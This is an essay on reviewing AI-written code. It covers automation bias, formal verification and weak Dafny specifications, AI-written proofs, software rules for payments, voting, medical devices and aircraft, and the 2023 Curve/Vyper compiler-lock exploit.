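The AI in this experiment was GPT-4, which is several generations old. It missed, for example, that a function for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8. If a current model finds most of the bugs, a reviewer who merely accepts its findings will do better than one who reads alone, so the 2024 finding of no benefit is probably out of date. But there is no obvious reason for people to become less drawn to the code the AI flags as models improve, and they may become more so as they come to trust the models.

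Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Yang and colleagues were still citing the 2024 result in October 2026. The same month, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called for controlled studies of automation bias (people's readiness to accept what a machine tells them) among reviewers of AI-written code. It also called for research on which evidence helps these reviewers, such as records of the tests an agent ran or a review by another AI.

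JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes marking the riskier parts of a change so that reviewers know where to read closely. The researchers, who worked with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more, point out that AI-written code looks equally reliable throughout, even where the model had little basis for its output. They haven't tested whether such marks help people find bugs. If the marks work as ChatGPT's comments did, reviewers will read the marked parts and skip the rest, which is fine only if the marks are in the right places.

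### What a proof proves

Formal verification can rule out mistakes for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. The programmer writes a specification in a precise notation, and a tool checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it. Strict compilers already guarantee a few fixed properties this way, such as memory safety in Rust, but formal verification lets the programmer choose the properties.

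The language Dafny has such a tool built in. This method is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the specification. It requires the result `b` to be in order, meaning that the number at any position `i` is no larger than the number at any later position `j`. The body of the method ignores the input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so it meets the specification, and Dafny accepts the program as proved.

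The proof is valid. The specification just fails to say that the result must contain the same numbers as the input, which most people would think too obvious to mention. Some plausible repairs also fail. Suppose the input is `[3, 1, 2]`:

| What the specification requires | A wrong result that it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | `[]` |
| It is in order and as long as the input | `[0, 0, 0]` |
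| It also contains only numbers from the input | `[1, 1, 1]` |
| It is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None |

In Dafny, the last version needs one more line:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats. With this line in place, Dafny rejects the method that returns an empty list.

A reviewer can now ignore the body of the method. An agent could write a sorting program hundreds of lines long, with meaningless names and no formatting, and if the proof succeeds, the result will be sorted. This is the strongest case for code that nobody reads. The reviewer still has to read the two `ensures` lines, and she has to read them differently from ordinary code, by asking what is missing. Everything in the faulty specification was true of a sorted list, so she could have found the mistake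 only that way.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that the shop charges each customer once probably relies on the bank's system handling each request once, which the shop's code cannot guarantee.

### AI-written proofs and specifications

Formal verification used to be too laborious for most software, mainly because experts had to write the proofs, but AI is starting to take over that work. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides verification into three steps: turning a person's request into a formal specification, writing code, and proving that the code meets the specification. It reports rapid progress on the third. AutoVerus, a 2025 system, writes machine-checked proofs for Rust programs.

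An AI can make any number of bad attempts at a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects them all. But no tool can check a formal specification against what the shop's owner wanted, because her wishes aren't written in a form it can read. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), Misu and colleagues found that Dafny specifications often have the wrong meaning even though the verifier accepts them.

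One remedy is to run the specification on examples. The owner of a sorting program could supply `[3, 1, 2]` with the right answer, `[1, 2, 3]`, and a few wrong ones, such as `[]`. A specification that accepts `[]` is too weak, and a person can see this without understanding Dafny. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI turns ordinary language into formal specifications, found that running specifications exposes errors that AI judges miss when reading them. But the method works only as well as the examples. Someone who forgot to include `[1, 1, 1]` among the wrong answers might accept the third specification in the table.

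*AfterVibe* recovers a specification from a programmer's conversation with an agent, after the agent has written the code. The specification is in ordinary language rather than formal notation, and it is shorter than the program. It counts as correct if an AI can use it to write a second program that behaves like the first. But if the shop's first program wrongly showed next week's price, a specification that reproduced the mistake would also count as correct.

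Zietsman accepts that no automatic check can catch a wrong specification, because every such check assumes the specification is correct. He would leave it to the software's users to catch those errors. He also says that specifications of a program's behaviour handle some problems badly, such as faults that appear only when a network partly fails, or a half-finished reorganisation that leaves two styles of code side by side. For the second kind, he thinks an AI reviewer that can see the whole codebase is useful, with a person deciding what to do about its findings.

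The old arguments about readable languages therefore return in the choice of specification. The owner's scenario about the notebook is easy to read, but it covers one product on one day. A more general rule might look like this:

```text
for every product p and day d:
    shown(p, d) = the price of p with the latest start date
                  that is not after d
```

This rule covers every product and every day, and it settles the question about next week's prices. It leaves out what to show if a product has no price yet, the case that originally crashed the shop's page, and which price to use if staff enter two that start on the same day. A programmer might notice both gaps, but the owner, who knows what the answers should be, may need help to read the rule.

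## Where a person must still be able to read the code

According to Osmani, how soon a field can stop reading its code depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. He expects every industry to stop closely reading most of its code, but only after it has found another sound basis for trusting what it ships. Osmani works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and admits that he isn't neutral. But someone who expects people to keep reading code could accept his rule and judge the checking and undoing to be harder than he does.

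Suppose a careful reading costs $50 per change and, once in 1,000 changes, catches a serious fault that the tests and AI reviewers missed. The team then spends $50,000 to catch each such fault, which is worthwhile only if the fault would have cost more than that to put right. If better automated checks leave only one such fault in 10,000 changes, the threshold rises to $500,000.

### An internal tool and a pacemaker

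Suppose someone at the online shop asks an agent for a one-off script that lists last week's ten best-selling products. She can check the list against a few sales records and ask for another script if it's wrong. Reading the code probably wouldn't be worth her time.

A throwaway script can do harm if it can do more than look things up. With full access to a shop's systems, it could delete orders or email every customer, and those emails couldn't be unsent. The harm from a failure depends on what the program can reach, however briefly it is used. The shop can reduce that harm without reading any of the code by giving the script a copy of the data to work on.

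A fault in a pacemaker's software can be hard to detect, and an update can't undo the harm it has already done. Runtime Verification warns in *The Future of Safety for Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2026) that a pacemaker can miscount a beat for years before anyone notices. The company sells software verification, but its point is sound, because a doctor may mistake a small pacing error for a change in the patient's heart. Even harmless faults are expensive. Wallace and Kuhn's *Software Quality Lessons From Medical Device Failure Data* analysed 342 software failures that injured nobody but still led manufacturers to recall their devices.

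Reading the code may not be enough for such devices. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed or gravely injured six people in the mid-1980s. According to Increment's *Inside the complex world of life-saving software*, a lone, inexperienced programmer based its software on that of two earlier machines, and the new machine lacked safeguards that its predecessors had. Some of those safeguards were physical, so a reviewer who read only the program would have had no reason to notice their absence.

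Osmani's rule doesn't account for who is harmed if unread code fails. A medical device maker that skips the reading saves its engineers' time, but patients bear much of the risk. A company that considers only the consequences for itself will therefore stop reading too early, which is one reason some fields have rules about how companies check software.

### What the rules require

Wang and Barr write that legal and regulatory mandates will require people to audit software for the foreseeable future. The main rules and standards in four cautious fields ask for less than that:

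| Field and rules | Must a person read the code? | Must the checker be independent? | Do the rules restrict the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | No | Only if a person does the review | No |
| US voting machines (VVSG 2.0) | Not explicitly, but a laboratory must examine it | Yes | Yes |
| Medical devices (IEC 62304) | No | No | No |
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | No, if a suitable tool does the check | Yes, for the most critical software | No, but each project must set coding rules |

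PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, contractually binds businesses that handle card data. WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released* reproduces its code review requirement. Businesses must review custom software's code for security vulnerabilities and correct any they find before releasing it, but the review may be manual, automated or both.

According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, a manual review must be done by someone other than the author who knows about secure coding, and management must approve the change. These conditions don't apply to automated reviews, so a company that replaces its human reviewers with a tool no longer has to have a second person review the code. The wording doesn't exclude an AI reviewer, but the company would still have to convince its assessor that the tool finds vulnerabilities.

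Organisations can be stricter than the standard. Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, which covers its card payment systems, requires a knowledgeable person other than the author to review changes.

The review that PCI DSS requires is also narrower than an ordinary code review, because the standard is about security. A review could satisfy PCI DSS even if it missed a bug that made the online shop display next week's price today.

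### Voting machines and the case of Rust

The US guidelines for voting machines come closest to the view that reviewers need readable languages. They are voluntary, but a system must comply with them to receive federal certification, which states can require (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

The guidelines require manufacturers to write a voting system's main logic in a high-level language with "block-structured exception handling". Such a language lets the programmer mark off a block of code and state once what should happen if anything in it fails, as Python does with `try` and `except`. Rust has no such blocks, which raised the question of whether manufacturers could use it.

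The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Review* (2025) gives two reasons for the requirement. Without structured handling, programmers must check for every possible error in every possible place, and the clutter obscures the program's logic and makes it harder to verify. The commission decided that Rust avoids both problems and accepted it. In Rust, a line that reads a ballot might look like this:

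```rust
let ballot = read_ballot(page)?;
```

The question mark passes any error to whichever function asked for the ballot. If the programmer leaves it out, `ballot` may hold an error instead of a ballot, and the compiler rejects any later line that treats it as a ballot. In Go, the usual equivalent is longer:

```go
ballot, err := readBallot(page)
if err != nil {
	return err
}
```

Go programmers write a check like this after almost every step that can fail. This is close to the commission's first complaint, so Go, which Google recommends to reviewers, might fare worse than Rust under the same reasoning. But the ruling concerns only Rust, and many Go programmers would reply that they can at least see where each error goes.

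The rules on style are stricter than those in the other three fields. They appear in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.1*, which the commission has since updated. A manufacturer must follow published coding conventions that cover naming and that at least two organisations outside the voting industry use. Each module must have a single purpose. The software mustn't take instructions from configuration files, which stops a manufacturer from changing what a machine does without changing the code the laboratory examined.

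A tool can check names and layout, but deciding whether a module has a single purpose takes judgement. Nothing in the assertions requires a person to make that decision, although whoever wrote them presumably expected one to.

These demands haven't ruled out newer languages. In September 2026, VotingWorks (2026), a nonprofit that makes voting equipment, announced the first federal certification of an open-source voting system. VotingWorks' *Software Overview* describes a codebase written in TypeScript and Rust, with automatic checkers that enforce the conventions.

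The guidelines also protect elections from faults that every reader of the code misses, by requiring that no software error can change the result undetectably. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement with paper ballots, which let officials check a result without trusting the code and correct it by counting the ballots again. This works only if somebody compares the paper with the machine's count.

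### Medical devices and aircraft

US regulators recognise IEC 62304 for medical devices and DO-178C for aircraft as ways to show that software is acceptable. Embedded Computing Design's *Keys to Developing Safety-Critical Software* states that the US mandates compliance with both, which is a little too strong, because a manufacturer can propose another way. In practice, most manufacturers follow the standards because a different route means more arguing with the regulator.

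IEC 62304, first published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sorts software by the harm it could do. If a failure couldn't injure anyone, the manufacturer doesn't have to verify units of code. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must choose a method of verifying each unit and set criteria for passing. If the injury could be serious or fatal, the criteria must also cover matters such as memory use and behaviour at the limits of the allowed inputs.

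The standard allows code to be checked by reading, testing, automated analysis or a mixture. It requires evidence that the checks were done, but it doesn't require a human reader or an independent one. A pacemaker manufacturer could in principle comply even if nobody had read its code, though it would have to explain why its other checks were good enough.

DO-178C is more demanding. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and for 30 of them, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. One of those 30 is to establish that the code meets its detailed requirements. The standard allows a tool to replace the second person if the tool's check is equivalent to a human one.

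DO-178C leaves each project to choose a programming language, or a restricted part of one, and requires it to set rules for the code's layout, names and complexity. The developers must also test the compiled program against its requirements, so reading the source is never the only evidence.

### Generated code that nobody has to review

Long before AI agents existed, aircraft were flying with code that people didn't have to review. Airbus, for example, has used a tool called SCADE for flight control software. Engineers draw a precise diagram of how the controls should respond, and a code generator turns it into C.

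People often call such generators "certified", but the usual term in aviation is "qualified", because regulators accept a tool as part of approving a particular aircraft or system. Unless the generator is qualified, developers have to check its C code against the diagram as if a programmer had written it.

For the most critical software, qualifying a code generator takes about as much care as writing the flight software. The tool's maker has to specify what the generator must produce from each kind of diagram it accepts, then test it thoroughly against that specification. The qualification covers a particular version and use, so a new version needs new evidence.

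The engineers still have to review the diagram, because a generator will turn a wrong diagram into wrong code. The diagram therefore has to be pleasant to read, though the C code generated from it no longer does. A similar change happened when compilers replaced handwritten assembly and programmers began reviewing source code instead.

Osmani thinks a coding agent can't be certified in this way because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. A developer could partly remove that obstacle by making the model's random choices repeatable. But unlike a diagram, a request as vague as the shop owner's has no single correct output that the agent could be shown to produce every time. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and each replacement would need its own evidence.

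An agent can still write aircraft software. Developers may use an unqualified tool if they verify everything it produces, but then they save time only on the writing. They could also have an agent write a code generator and qualify the generator. It would need extensive checking once, but after that people wouldn't have to review the code it produced.

### Vyper and the lock that didn't lock

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Developers usually can't change a contract's code once it is in use, and nobody can reverse a theft without unusual cooperation. Osmani's second cost is therefore very high, and developers often pay outside auditors to read the code before it goes into use.

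Vyper, a language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, is meant for people who must be able to read the code. According to its documentation, simplicity for the reader matters more than for the writer, and misleading code should be as hard as possible to write. Its designers left out features that hide what a program does, such as class inheritance, which lets one part of a program take on behaviour defined in another.

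On 30 July 2023, attackers began draining several pools on Curve, an exchange whose contracts were written in Vyper. A pool holds coins that many people have deposited, and each depositor owns shares in it. The attackers exploited the point in a withdrawal after the pool pays out the coins but before it cancels the shares. On Ethereum, a payment can start a program belonging to the recipient, which can call the pool again before the withdrawal finishes.

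In this simplified example, the attacker owns half of a pool of 100 coins and withdraws everything:

| Step | Coins in the pool | Shares on record | Attacker's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The pool pays the attacker 50 coins | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The attacker's program deposits the 50 coins again | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| The pool cancels the 50 shares from the withdrawal | 100 | 150 | 100 |

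At the second step, the pool has 100 shares on record for only 50 coins, so each share seems to be worth half a coin and the deposit buys 100 shares. The attacker ends up with two thirds of the pool instead of half, at the other depositors' expense.

This kind of attack was well known, and Curve's programmers had guarded against it. Slightly shortened, the deposit and withdrawal functions began like this:

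```python
@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...):

@nonreentrant("lock")
def remove_liquidity(...):
```

The marker above each function closes a lock while the function runs. Both functions name the same lock, so a deposit shouldn't be able to start during a withdrawal. But three versions of the Vyper compiler, released in 2021, gave each function a separate lock, so a deposit could start while a withdrawal was still running.

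The attackers, some of whom were trying to protect the funds, took roughly $70 million and later returned most of it. Vyper's developers had fixed the fault in a new version of the compiler in December 2021, apparently without realising what it meant for contracts already in use, which still contained the faulty locks.

An auditor could have read and understood every line of the pool's source code and still approved it, because the source was correct. A mathematical proof about the source would also have missed the fault if it assumed that the compiler worked. The fault was visible in the compiled program, which used two locks, and in the compiler's own source code. A test that attempted a deposit during a withdrawal would also have exposed it, if the team had run the test on the compiled contract.

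The disaster suggests a drawback of choosing an unusual language for its readability. A compiler that few people use gets less testing than a popular one, and reading the source code can't make up for that. But one disaster doesn't show that Vyper's readability is useless, since nobody knows how many other faults it helped auditors find.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable code. In July 2026, he announced that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote and relied instead on many kinds of tests and quality checks. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) reports that he first wondered how Martin could know the code was correct, then remembered that reading code had never been foolproof either. Seemann adds that Martin has since reversed his decision to rely on this system of checks.

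Existing rules partly separate responsibility for code from reading it. Under PCI DSS, the manager who approves a manually reviewed change can be someone with formal responsibility for releases, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed it. The reviewer must know about secure coding, but the standard doesn't require this of the manager. Osmani likewise wants a person to be responsible for each decision to ship, and lets that person decide how closely to examine the code.

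Legal liability often depends more on the harm caused than on who read the code. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If defective software injures someone, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, so a thorough code review isn't a defence in itself. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by pointing out that an agent wrote the code.

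But the directive gives companies a reason to keep their code understandable. If a case is so technical that an injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect once the person has shown that it's likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption, which is hard if nobody there can explain the program. An AI model could help explain it, but the other side's expert would want to check the explanation against the code.

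A company in this position needs people who can read its code after an accident, even if nobody read it before. These investigators might spend weeks on one fault, while a daily reviewer may have only minutes for each change, so a language that is slow to read would be less of a problem for the investigators. They would still need meaningful names and a record of what the program was supposed to do.
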